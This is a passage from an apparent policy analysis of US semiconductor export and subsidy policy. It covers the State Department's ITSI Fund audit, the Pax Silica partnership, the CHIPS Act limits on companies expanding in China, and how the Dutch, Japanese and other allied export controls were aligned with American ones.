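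The other two principles concerned how to define and schedule projects. The manual lets an office choose between a logic model and a project charter. The auditors accepted that choice, but they thought the department should also have recorded each project's justification, scope, stakeholders and main products. They also found no detailed schedule. Milestones had date ranges such as "Fall 2022 – Spring 2023", and offices kept inconsistent timelines.

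The auditors also found that the department had not designated a lead official or a management structure, although two deputy secretaries of state had led informal planning groups. The manual did not require the department to do so, but the auditors recommended it because so many of the department's staff change jobs every few years.

They made three recommendations:

- the budget bureau should write guidance for complex programmes that involve several bureaus;
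- it should give offices a way to document their reasons when they do not follow the manual in full;
- the Deputy Secretary of State should designate a formal lead and management structure for the CHIPS Act work.

The department rejected the first two recommendations. It argued that the CHIPS Act had created several separate programmes, each with its own bureau and plan, so another layer of guidance would only complicate matters. It also objected to a passage in the draft audit that would have required the budget bureau to approve every departure from the manual, pointing out that the department ran more than 400 programmes. The inspector general dropped that passage. The department agreed with the aim of the third recommendation but insisted that the two deputy secretaries were already in charge.

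The department had a fair point about schedules, because its offices were still designing their programmes when the auditors arrived. The offices complained that requests for documents were taking staff away from that work. The department's answer on leadership is less convincing, because deputy secretaries are political appointees who usually leave with the president who chose them, and both posts changed hands after the 2024 election. The auditors had found only one senior office with a designated contact for the CHIPS Act work, that of the under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment. That under secretary has since been replaced and the post renamed.

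The department later conceded on the guidance. The tracking page for the first recommendation, State Department OIG's *AUD-SI-24-20-01*, lists it as closed and implemented. The third was the only one of the three still open at the end of March 2026, according to State Department OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress*. Its tracking page, State Department OIG's *AUD-SI-24-20-03*, lists it as "resolved" but open. In the inspector general's terms, that means the department has offered an acceptable plan but has not yet proved that it carried the plan out.

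### The ITSI money in 2025 and 2026

Another $100 million was due in each of fiscal 2025, 2026 and 2027, the last of which began in October 2026. There appears to be no public account of what the department did with this money. Congress had already appropriated it, so unlike the Pax Silica Fund, this fund did not depend on a new vote each year.

In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration paused foreign aid for a review, and it later closed USAID, one of the agencies that could have carried out ITSI projects. It is unclear which projects the department continued or ended, and how much of the $500 million it has left. The audit does not resolve this because it covered only fiscal 2023. The recommendation about a formal lead is still open, which suggests that outsiders may still find it hard to identify one official who could answer.

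### Pax Silica

The State Department's public effort has moved to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration with the United States, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the meeting but did not sign, Azernews reported.

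Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the Pax Silica in January 2026, and India followed in February, on the last day of its AI Impact Summit. Bhandari (2026) noted in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that India signed sooner than many observers had expected.

A larger group joined Pax Silica around a summit that American officials held at the US Institute of Peace in Washington on 25 June, according to Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The new signatories included Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands, and the total number of supporters passed 20, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), by the news agency IANS. The European Commission signed for the EU as a whole, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

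At the summit Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which favoured pro-growth policies over restrictions. He also announced "Pax Pass", a platform to speed the movement of valuable goods in the AI supply chain, and the Foundry School, a workforce programme with Stanford University. The department committed $50 million in foreign assistance.

#### What signatories must do about exports to China

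The governments that signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in December 2025 took on no duty to restrict exports to China, which the declaration does not mention. They recognise only the value of working together when they enforce "our respective policies" for keeping sensitive technology safe. Each government therefore keeps its own policy and can sign without changing its export licences. The signatories also "intend" to take complementary action against non-market practices "as appropriate".

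The declaration overlaps with the six commitments that Congress asked the department to promote in section 9905. Its signatories refer to non-market practices, investment security and the protection of technology, but they do not promise to disclose subsidies or harmonise export controls.

Ten governments, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went somewhat further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on a common description of what needs protection, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It covers critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks, and sensitive technologies that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage. The ten also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

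A shared description could eventually help governments write matching control lists, since officials would already agree on why an immersion scanner, for example, is sensitive. But the ten governments did not agree on a list or on how to license the items on it. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations. The Netherlands, which licenses ASML's scanners, was not among the ten, so it has not accepted even the shared description. Germany, the EU and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips at stake, were also absent.

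The Chinese government's science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, took the San Francisco Declaration more seriously. Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group "an exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The group is selective, and American officials are fairly open about wanting to depend less on China. But "blockading" overstates what these two texts do, since neither stops any shipments, and the restrictions that do are in national export laws.

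Pax Silica probably grew so quickly because it has no conditions. More than 20 governments have supported it within a year, while none has joined the Security Fund since 2021. The Netherlands could sign in June 2026 without asking whether its licensing policy was equivalent to the American one, and Washington did not have to make a finding that might have embarrassed either side. But without conditions, one can infer almost nothing about a country's controls from its signature.

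#### The Pax Silica Fund and its money

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund. The fund would support critical minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chain infrastructure. The department hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add money of their own, and it promised to work with Congress on the allocation.

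After an announcement of this kind, Congress must appropriate the money, or the department must find it within an existing appropriation. Officials then "obligate" it by signing a contract or grant, and disburse it when they pay the recipient. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) searched the records in November and could not establish that any of the $250 million had reached any of these stages. It is also unclear whether the department might draw on the ITSI Fund, whose purposes would cover much of the same work.

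The smaller of the two totals announced for the consortium of investors, $1 trillion and $4 trillion, is 4,000 times the proposed American contribution. Investors can reach totals like these by counting all the assets they manage, or everything they might invest over many years, not just money they have promised to a particular mine or factory. Congress has no part in these sums.

The most concrete project so far is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that the department wants to try in Panama. Companies would submit cryptographic proof of what a shipment contains, and software would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find discrepancies. Customs officers could then concentrate on suspicious cargo and let trusted shippers through faster. If it worked, the system could help catch smuggled AI chips, though officers would still need the legal power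 to stop them.

The department invited applications on 12 August 2026 and closed the competition eight days later. It offered up to $50 million to cover both the Panama trial and a possible extension to other countries. This may be the same $50 million it had committed in June. The public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0, possibly for clerical reasons. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm a winner, a signed award or the start of any work.

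In the statement accompanying its fiscal 2027 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica. The request is not an enacted requirement, and a strategy could satisfy it without naming any recipient of funding.

### How far the money could go

The State Department's sums are small compared with the cost of an advanced chip factory or with equipment sales to China. Advanced factories cost tens of billions of dollars, so $20 billion is a conservative estimate for one. The five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to Chinese buyers in 2024, or about $104 million a day.

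| Sum | Share of a $20 billion factory | Time toolmakers took to sell as much to China in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona State University award, $13.8 million | 0.07% | 3 hours |
| Four chip offices in fiscal 2023, $57.05 million | 0.3% | 13 hours |
| Proposed Pax Silica Fund, $250 million | 1.25% | 2.4 days |
| ITSI Fund over five years, $500 million | 2.5% | 4.8 days |

America's domestic chip subsidies are much closer to the size of the industry than the ITSI Fund is. The Commerce Department has disbursed $13.1 billion in CHIPS awards to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to Manufacturing Dive, citing GAO, Congress's audit office. That averages about $546 million per company, slightly more than the entire ITSI Fund. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) adds that nine of the 49 projects have won their awards since July 2025.

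The tax credit is larger still, and no country that hosts an ITSI project can expect comparable support from the US government. A company that builds a $20 billion factory in the United States could claim up to $7 billion if all of its spending qualified for the 35% rate. The company must begin construction before 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*.

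Public money can attract private money, and officials cite this when they defend small funds. If every ITSI dollar brought in ten from investors, which would be an excellent result, the whole fund would attract $5 billion, or a quarter of the cost of one factory. The DFC can operate on a larger scale because it lends and expects repayment. In 2021 it committed $300 million to a single company that was buying and expanding data centres in Africa, three times what the ITSI Fund receives in a year.

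The price of an advanced factory is also a poor benchmark for much of this work, because packaging plants, mineral refineries and mobile networks cost far less. A few million dollars can pay for the engineering and legal studies that banks want before they lend. Chip supply chains depend on some minerals that trade in quite small volumes, so $250 million might make a real difference there. In a country with only a handful of licensing officers, American training could change how the export control office works within a year or two.

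In each of these cases, the government already wants to act but lacks the staff, the studies or the credit. The Dutch and Japanese governments have experienced licensing officials and plenty of money. For them, the drawbacks of restricting exports to China are their companies' lost sales and possible retaliation from Beijing, and the State Department's chip funds are too small to compensate for either. In fiscal 2023, the department's four chip offices together received less than the assumed $60 million price of one ASML NXT:1980i lithography machine.

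## China limits attached to company subsidies

The Commerce Department has awarded about $31.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants, according to GAO. Every company that accepts a grant signs a contract limiting what it may do in China. These limits, which officials call guardrails, bind companies such as Samsung and TSMC directly and, unlike the Security Fund's equivalence condition, require nothing of their home governments. Congress wrote the guardrails into the Act in 2022, and Commerce set the details in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023).

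### The ten-year limit on expansion

For ten years after a CHIPS award, the recipient may not materially expand its chip manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern", which means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The limit also covers its corporate group, generally companies linked by at least 80% ownership. Manufacturing includes fabricating chips, packaging them and producing wafers. Making chipmaking equipment does not count, so a toolmaker with a CHIPS grant could open a tool factory in Shanghai.

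The contract records how many wafers each existing Chinese factory can process in a year. The company breaches the limit if it raises that capacity by more than 5% over the ten years by adding a cleanroom, a production line or other space. Better machines in the same rooms do not count toward the limit, even if they increase output. In December 2023 the Department of Commerce amended the rule to clarify that building a new factory also counts as expansion.

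The limits are looser for "legacy" chips, which are logic chips of the 28-nanometre generation or older and memory chips less advanced than those covered by the October 2022 export rules. TSMC's plant in Nanjing makes both 28- and 16-nanometre chips, so only part of its output qualifies. Commerce does not count some older chips as legacy, such as radiation-hardened ones, because it considers them critical to national security.

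| Capacity gained from added space in China | Advanced chips | Legacy chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Above 5% but below 10% | Breach | Allowed at existing plants |
| 10% or more, or a new plant | Breach | Allowed only if the plant mainly serves the local market |

A plant mainly serves the local market if at least 85% of its output, by value, goes into finished products used there. A new plant in China making $1 billion of chips a year would therefore need at least $850 million of them to go into products used in China. A chip in a phone assembled in Shenzhen and sold in France would not count.

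### Joint research and repayment

Recipients also may not knowingly conduct joint research on sensitive chip technology with a "foreign entity of concern", or license related know-how to one. These entities include any company organised under Chinese law or based mainly in China, and any company on the Entity List. Sensitive technology covers chip-related items that the United States controls for national security or regional stability reasons, plus others that Commerce lists separately, including silicon photonics and chips for quantum computers. Recipients may continue projects that began before the rule if the contract lists them.

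A recipient must tell Commerce about any significant expansion it plans in China, even one it believes the rule allows, and a senior executive must certify the details. Commerce can then demand up to the full grant back or accept an agreement that reduces the security risk. If the recipient itself breaks the research ban, Congress requires Commerce to recover the whole award. Commerce can impose a smaller penalty if a parent or sister company does the forbidden research.

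Commerce expected at most ten notifications a year and thought reviewing them would cost about $110,000. It also expected to catch secret expansions easily, since a chip factory takes years to equip and the trade press follows such projects. That seems right for factories, but outsiders can see far less of a joint research project.

### The tax credit and Chinese equipment

Congress attached a similar limit to the investment tax credit. The ten years run from when the company puts the subsidised building or machine into service. If it materially expands advanced chipmaking in China during that time, it must pay back the entire credit on that property through a higher tax bill. It can avoid this by abandoning the expansion within 45 days of a notice from the tax authorities. The credit's exception for legacy chips has no 85% test, and the credit does not ban joint research. Congress raised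 the credit's rate in 2025, which increases the amount a company would have to repay.

According to Commerce's guidance to companies, recipients may not spend CHIPS grants on goods or services from a foreign entity of concern, which rules out Chinese toolmakers. But a company can spend its grant on an ASML scanner and buy a Chinese etching machine with its own money. The Chip EQUIP Act would close this gap by barring recipients from buying Chinese tools for subsidised projects. Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in 2025.

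The Trump administration has renegotiated many of the grant contracts. GAO found that Commerce amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026, mostly changing terms on projects, deadlines, training and profit sharing. In August 2025, Commerce dropped Intel's remaining construction milestones in exchange for 9.9% of the company's shares. GAO does not list the China limits among the changes, but the Intel deal shows that Commerce and a company can substantially rewrite a contract if both agree.

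### A worked example: Samsung in Texas and Xi'an

In December 2024 Commerce awarded Samsung $4.745 billion for its chip factories in Texas. Samsung also makes flash storage in Xi'an, and those chips have too many layers to count as legacy. If its contract recorded a capacity of 2.4 million wafers a year there, Samsung could add space for another 120,000 a year, but adding a cleanroom for 240,000 would breach the limit.

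If Commerce had paid the full $4.745 billion, it could then demand the money back with interest. If Samsung had also claimed the full $7 billion credit on a $20 billion factory, it would owe that to the tax authorities. The total of $11.745 billion would equal about $4,900 for every extra wafer that Xi'an made over ten years, so Samsung would need at least that much profit per wafer to break even.

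Samsung would owe nothing if it got the same 240,000 wafers by replacing old machines in its existing cleanrooms, or if it waited for the limits to expire. The grant contract's limit ends in December 2034, but the tax limit on machines that start operating in Texas in 2027 lasts until 2037.

### What the companies objected to

Commerce received 27 submissions on its draft rule. In its replies, it made concessions on ordinary business practices but kept the thresholds.

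Several companies argued that a 5% limit would freeze their Chinese factories for a decade, because a chipmaker has to keep upgrading its machines to stay competitive. Commerce kept the figure but agreed to count only growth from added space. This was a large concession, since better machines can greatly increase a factory's output. Companies also wanted to raise the 10% limit for legacy plants to 15% or 25%. Commerce refused, arguing that more legacy production in China could destabilise the world market and leave the American military dependent on Chinese chips.

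The 85% test drew two objections. Some companies thought "predominantly" should mean 50%, or 70% at most. Commerce replied that Congress had used 85% to define "predominantly engaged" in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law. Chipmakers also pointed out that they sell to distributors and device makers and often don't know where their chips end up. Commerce told them to develop ways of finding out. Its reasoning was sound, because a test based on the first sale would count every chip that a Chinese factory puts into a product for export. But a company that can't trace its chips still can't safely rely on the exception.

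Commerce exempted patent licensing, work on technical standards and projects within a corporate group from the research ban. It refused to limit the ban to technology already covered by American export rules. It argued that recipients could reasonably accept stricter terms than other exporters because the grants were meant to support American technological leadership.

### Licences for Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

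Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC also need American permission to bring American machines into their Chinese plants, whether or not they take a subsidy. For about two years they had "validated end-user" status, which let named factories receive these machines without individual licences. In September 2025 BIS removed the Samsung and SK hynix plants from the programme, effective 31 December, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS did the same to TSMC's Nanjing site, Fortune (2025) reported.

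BIS replaced the status with annual licences. Samsung and SK hynix received theirs for 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). TSMC said its Nanjing plant had one too, according to the aggregator Particle.news. The 2027 licences had reportedly not arrived by 9 December 2026 (Kwon Seo-a, *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*, iNews24, 2026). A draft defence bill would exempt existing foreign-owned plants from planned new controls, but their owners would still need the annual licences.

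The US Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it did not plan to license equipment that would expand or upgrade plants in China. Yet Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on upgrades to their Chinese flash storage lines through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks grow* (Wang, 2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Samsung told Reuters it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington. Commerce therefore seems to tolerate some upgrades, but it is unclear which.

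#### The New York factories that SK hynix did not build

SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash storage factories in Marcy, New York. SK hynix wanted to help pay for them by making more chips, including more advanced ones, at its plant in Dalian, which had an empty cleanroom dating from 2023. It argued that installing machines in the cleanroom would not expand capacity. Commerce officials disagreed, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), though they had not formally refused a licence. The plan also needed a waiver of the Treasury's restrictions on American investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting for Commerce to decide.

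The guardrails might have allowed what licensing officials resisted at SK hynix's Dalian plant. The ten-year limit applies there because SK hynix has a CHIPS grant for a packaging plant in Indiana. But machines count toward that limit only if they come with added space or a new production line, a fixed threshold that licensing officials do not have. Commerce may also record the planned capacity of a plant that is still being equipped.

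Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December, as The Korea Times reported in *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory* (2026). The state governor's office blamed the Trump administration. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts who thought American restrictions were cutting off money for American factories. Lee (2026) made a related argument from a position friendlier to Washington in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, saying that the United States risks burdening the companies whose investment it needs.

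The licence delay clearly mattered, because Solidigm had made the American project conditional on approval, but it was probably not the only cause. Flash storage prices fell across all product lines in November, TrendForce expected a surplus in 2027, and one of the people who confirmed the decision also cited the weak market. Commerce also had a reason to hesitate, because approval would have put more advanced chip production in China in return for factories in New York.

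### Conditions in Japan, South Korea and the European Union

Japan's conditions mostly protect its own supply. Under a law amended in 2021, a company that takes a subsidy for an advanced chip factory must keep producing for at least ten years, increase output during shortages and guard against technology leaks. TSMC accepted these terms for up to ¥476 billion towards its first factory in Kumamoto. In 2024 the economy ministry tightened the rules on leaks in a second scheme, which covers older chips, equipment and materials. Recipients must restrict access to their core technology and consult the ministry before transferring it abroad. These rules apply to any destination, although China is an obvious concern.

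South Korea supports chipmakers mainly through tax credits, which since 2025 have covered 20% of a large company's investment in chip facilities. The credits do not limit expansion in China. Separate laws address technology leaks by requiring companies to get government approval to export certain strategic technologies and to report exports of some others. These laws apply whether or not a company has claimed a credit, and they can cover transfers to its own plants abroad. Samsung may therefore need permission from Seoul to transfer its manufacturing process to its Xi'an plant, and from Washington for the machines.

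In the European Union, national governments pay most of the subsidies and the European Commission approves them. In August 2024 it approved €5 billion of German aid for a factory in Dresden that TSMC is building with three European partners. One condition is that the factory give priority to European orders during a supply crisis. Companies that seek special status under the EU's 2023 Chips Act must also protect trade secrets and show that no foreign government's supply demands would prevent them from filling those orders. Such demands could come from the United States as well as China.

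Of these governments, only the U.S. government appears to cap a recipient's growth in China by percentage. A company subsidized by several of them must meet each one's conditions, but these rarely conflict, because a promise to produce in Kumamoto or Dresden does not require expansion in China.

### What a company's contract cannot reach

Commerce can enforce a guardrail far more easily than the State Department could enforce a promise from an allied government, because the contract specifies a number of wafers, the company could lose money it has already received, and American officials don't have to judge another country's licensing policy.

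A CHIPS grant contract binds only the recipient and its corporate group. Samsung's promise about its Xi'an factory does not stop a South Korean toolmaker from equipping a factory for YMTC, a Chinese flash storage maker that competes with Samsung. Only the South Korean government, or the United States if it claimed jurisdiction over the tools, could restrict all such sales. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips in Xiamen, has no CHIPS grant to repay if it expands there. Chinese companies can't receive the grants, so the guardrails do not limit their growth. If demand for flash storage rises while Samsung and SK hynix limit their expansion in China, YMTC may meet that demand instead.

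Annual licences cover more companies, require no American subsidies, and let officials change the terms every year. But they apply only to goods under American jurisdiction, which gives allied companies a reason to buy machines elsewhere. Uncertainty about the terms also makes long-term planning difficult, because a chip factory takes years to pay for itself. In December, Samsung and SK hynix were still waiting to learn what they could install in January.

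## How Japan, the Netherlands and others aligned their controls

On 27 January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials met Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, in Washington and reached an understanding on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The three governments did not publish it. The Security Fund had no money and played no part. Fortune (2023) reported that White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed the talks but declined to say whether there was a deal.

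### The understanding of January 2023

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that people who knew the deal's contents confirmed that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China. The two countries would also stop their companies from backfilling, or replacing the American machines that China could no longer buy. Some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding" because they had yet to settle the details.

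Backfilling was the larger danger for Washington. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In that case, American toolmakers would have lost their Chinese sales for nothing. The Biden administration took that risk in October 2022 because Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show allies that it would bear costs before asking them to.

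CSIS expected the agreed controls to begin at immersion scanners, the deep ultraviolet machines that Chinese factories need for chips of 16 nanometres and below. The Dutch had stopped licensing EUV scanners for China in 2019, so an agreement limited to those would have added little. The oldest scanners still on sale use technology from the 1980s and are no help in making advanced chips. The first Dutch rule largely matched CSIS's forecast, although it covered only the newer immersion models.

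The secrecy was meant to protect the Dutch and the Japanese from Chinese retaliation. It did not help much, since China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in March 2023 that "China won't just swallow this". It also left companies uncertain. ASML told investors it could not yet say what the new controls would mean for it in the medium or long term, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023). Because no text has been published, nobody outside the three governments can compare what the Dutch and Japanese promised with what they later did.

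### Dutch rules from 2023 to 2025

On 8 March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the new controls in a letter to parliament that mentioned neither China nor the United States. They took effect on 1 September. The government gazette, the Staatscourant, published the legal text as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). The regulation requires a licence to send certain machines out of the EU, along with their specially designed parts, software and technical know-how. It covers lithography scanners, some deposition machines and the thin membranes that protect EUV masks.

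The scanner rule depends on a small change to a formula. The Wassenaar list already covered machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, but it calculates that figure as the wavelength times k, divided by the numerical aperture, with k set at 0.35. For an immersion scanner, this gives 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 50 nanometres, so the list doesn't cover it. The Dutch kept the 45-nanometre limit but set k at 0.25, which brings the same scanner down to 36 nanometres, so it now needs a licence. A dry scanner with an aperture of 0.93 comes out at 52 nanometres and still doesn't need one.

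A second test exempted the older immersion machines based on overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner aligns one layer's pattern on the layer below. In 2023 the Dutch controlled only scanners with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. On 7 September 2024 they extended the rule to errors of up to 2.40 nanometres, which added two more ASML models, according to TrendForce's *Netherlands Expands Export Control over ASML’s Two DUV Machines* (2024). TRT World reported that ASML called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances. The company had already needed American licences for some sales of these machines.

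Customs officials can ask an applicant for the sales contract, and the minister can withdraw a licence on foreign policy or security grounds. The ministry expected 24 applications initially and about 20 a year after that. Schreinemacher described the policy as country-neutral, with officials judging each application on the product, its use, the end user and the destination. If the Dutch have adopted a presumption of denial for some Chinese factories, they need not publish it.

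In April 2025 the Dutch added measuring and inspection equipment to their export controls, such as machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on a patterned wafer. The Dutch government's *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025) described the extension as covering "only a very limited number of technologies and goods", but officials in Beijing protested.

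In September 2025, the European Commission added many items from the Dutch list to the EU's common control list, and from 15 November every member state had to require licences to export them. These items include the newer immersion scanners. Older immersion scanners stayed under Dutch national control, along with several deposition and inspection machines, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025).

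The Dutch had a political reason to want a common EU control list. Rogowsky, a trade economist, writes in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026) that they worried about being the only EU country China could single out for retaliation. A common list spreads that risk, but each government still decides its own export licences, and the EU cannot make a government refuse one.

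### Japan's rules

Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment in March 2023, and they took effect in July. The list was broader than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make more kinds of machines. It covered equipment for deposition, etching, cleaning, heat treatment, lithography and mask inspection, and affected Nikon, Tokyo Electron, Screen and Advantest, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*.

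Japan's controls were formally broader than America's because they applied to every destination. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". The controls were probably milder in practice, however. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, and Nishimura expected little effect on Japanese companies' earnings. About half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment still went to China in the first three quarters of 2024.

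Japan expanded its export control list again in September 2024, adding scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest chips. In October the two leading members of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to the Japanese ambassador asking for "urgent action" on equipment sales to China. In January 2025 Japan's economy ministry announced plans to control 21 more items, including advanced chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry accused "certain countries" of abusing export controls and reserved the right to respond.

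The months between the announcement and enforcement of the controls in 2023 gave Chinese factories time to stock up. They imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. These figures, which the Financial Times calculated from Chinese customs data, appear in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

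### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and has a smaller equipment industry, but by March 2025 it had not restricted any advanced chip technology beyond the multilateral lists. About 60% of its chip exports went to customers in China in 2022, including companies such as Apple that assemble products there. Until August 2024, its law also tied export controls to the four international control regimes, including Wassenaar. Lawmakers then added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", so South Korea can now copy controls agreed by a smaller group, such as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

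South Korea has been stricter about know-how. Its approval rule for technology exports covers 76 listed national core technologies, and in September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees accused of trying to steal trade secrets for a Chinese chipmaker. These laws protect South Korean industry from competitors, but they can also stop some of the transfers that American controls are meant to stop.

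After October 2022, Taiwan announced that it would support enforcement of the American foreign direct product rule. Its own law also lists China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment, so Taiwan comes closest of these partners to a countrywide control. It also keeps a list of restricted companies, to which it added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025.

Taiwan has had more trouble controlling people and chips than machines. Staff who work on core technologies need permission to travel to China, but a Taiwanese research institute found in 2024 that the Chinese chip designer Bitmain employed engineers working remotely from Taiwan. TSMC also made chips for the Chinese design company Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei.

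Germany matters mainly as a supplier of parts. In early 2024, American officials asked it to stop Carl Zeiss from shipping optical components for advanced chipmaking to China, but the German government was reluctant. In July 2024, however, it added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national control list. German officials told CSIS (2025) that they did this to align with American controls. They added that German export controls apply in principle to all countries, and that singling one out requires sanctions.

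### What allied law allows

Allied governments have enough legal power to control more machines, but much less power to name Chinese companies or restrict engineers' work. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state require licences for items outside the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch used it in 2023, and Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law, so neither needed a new statute.

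The EU has no equivalent of the American Entity List. Its members can restrict a named company only through sanctions, which all 27 governments must approve. Japan added 42 entities to its end-user list in January 2025, but that list covers organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. South Korea's list follows UN sanctions.

Dutch export controls generally cover only listed machines. For these, officials see the end user in every application and can refuse SMIC while approving a maker of car chips. An ordinary machine such as an ASML dry scanner is not on the list, so ASML can generally ship one to a factory where SMIC makes advanced chips, unless officials suspect a military or weapons use. An American company selling an equally ordinary etching machine to the same factory would need a licence, and BIS would presume denial.

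Controls on services are even harder to align. Allied governments restrict technical help mainly when it supports weapons of mass destruction or, in the EU, some military uses. The United States did the same until October 2022, when BIS told Americans that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" support for such weapons. BIS argued that China uses advanced chips in supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. The allies have not adopted this reading, so a Dutch engineer can advise a Chinese chipmaker in some cases where an American would need a licence.

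CSIS concludes that allies have most or all of the powers they need but are short of enforcement staff and political will. The 2023 rules support this conclusion for controls on machines. It is less convincing for controls on named companies and services, because ministers would have to stretch a weapons clause, as BIS did, or ask their parliaments for new powers.

No ally has anything like the foreign direct product rule either. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese companies responded by moving some production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Without such a rule, this was legal, but it defeated the purpose of the controls.

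### American exemptions for matching controls

In September 2024 BIS began requiring licences to export certain quantum computing, 3D printing and advanced chipmaking items to anywhere in the world, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024). It exempted countries that had put matching controls on the same items, an equivalence condition that needed no money from Congress. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* explains that exporters can send these items to, between and within those countries without applying for individual licences.

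BIS decides item by item which countries qualify for the licence exception and lists them in a public table, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for microscopes. It published the rule on 6 September and added Denmark, Finland and Japan to parts of the table on 17 September, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). After that change, an American supplier no longer had to apply for a licence to ship the newly covered items to a Japanese chipmaker. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls, Including for Quantum Chips* (2024) reported that BIS expected more countries to adopt similar controls soon.

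The second exemption, from the December 2024 extension of the foreign direct product rule, was worth far more to toolmakers. The extension covered sales of practically any foreign chipmaking machine to certain Chinese factories. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, because American officials had decided that South Korea lacked "equivalent controls". The officials left open the possibility of exempting South Korea later if it adopted such controls.

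If a Japanese company and a South Korean company each want to sell a similar etching machine from their home country to a Chinese factory covered by the December rule, they face different procedures. The Japanese company needs a licence from its own government if the machine is on Japan's list, and otherwise can usually ship it. The South Korean company must apply to the US government. Even if the Japanese and US governments would both have refused the sale, Japanese officials still decide on the Japanese machine and can weigh Japan's interests.

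These exemptions avoid two of the Security Fund's main problems. Congress does not have to appropriate anything, and BIS can exempt a country within days of it adopting new controls. A partner can also benefit without matching all of American licensing policy. BIS can change what partners must do to qualify by adding an item to its own list and waiting for them to follow.

But the exemptions require less than section 9905 does. Japan qualified without any public commitment to a presumption of denial, and the Netherlands qualified without controls on its citizens' work in China. An exempt country can even leave its companies freer than American ones. The exemptions are also a limited incentive, since South Korea had still not used its legal power to adopt matching controls three months after the December rule.

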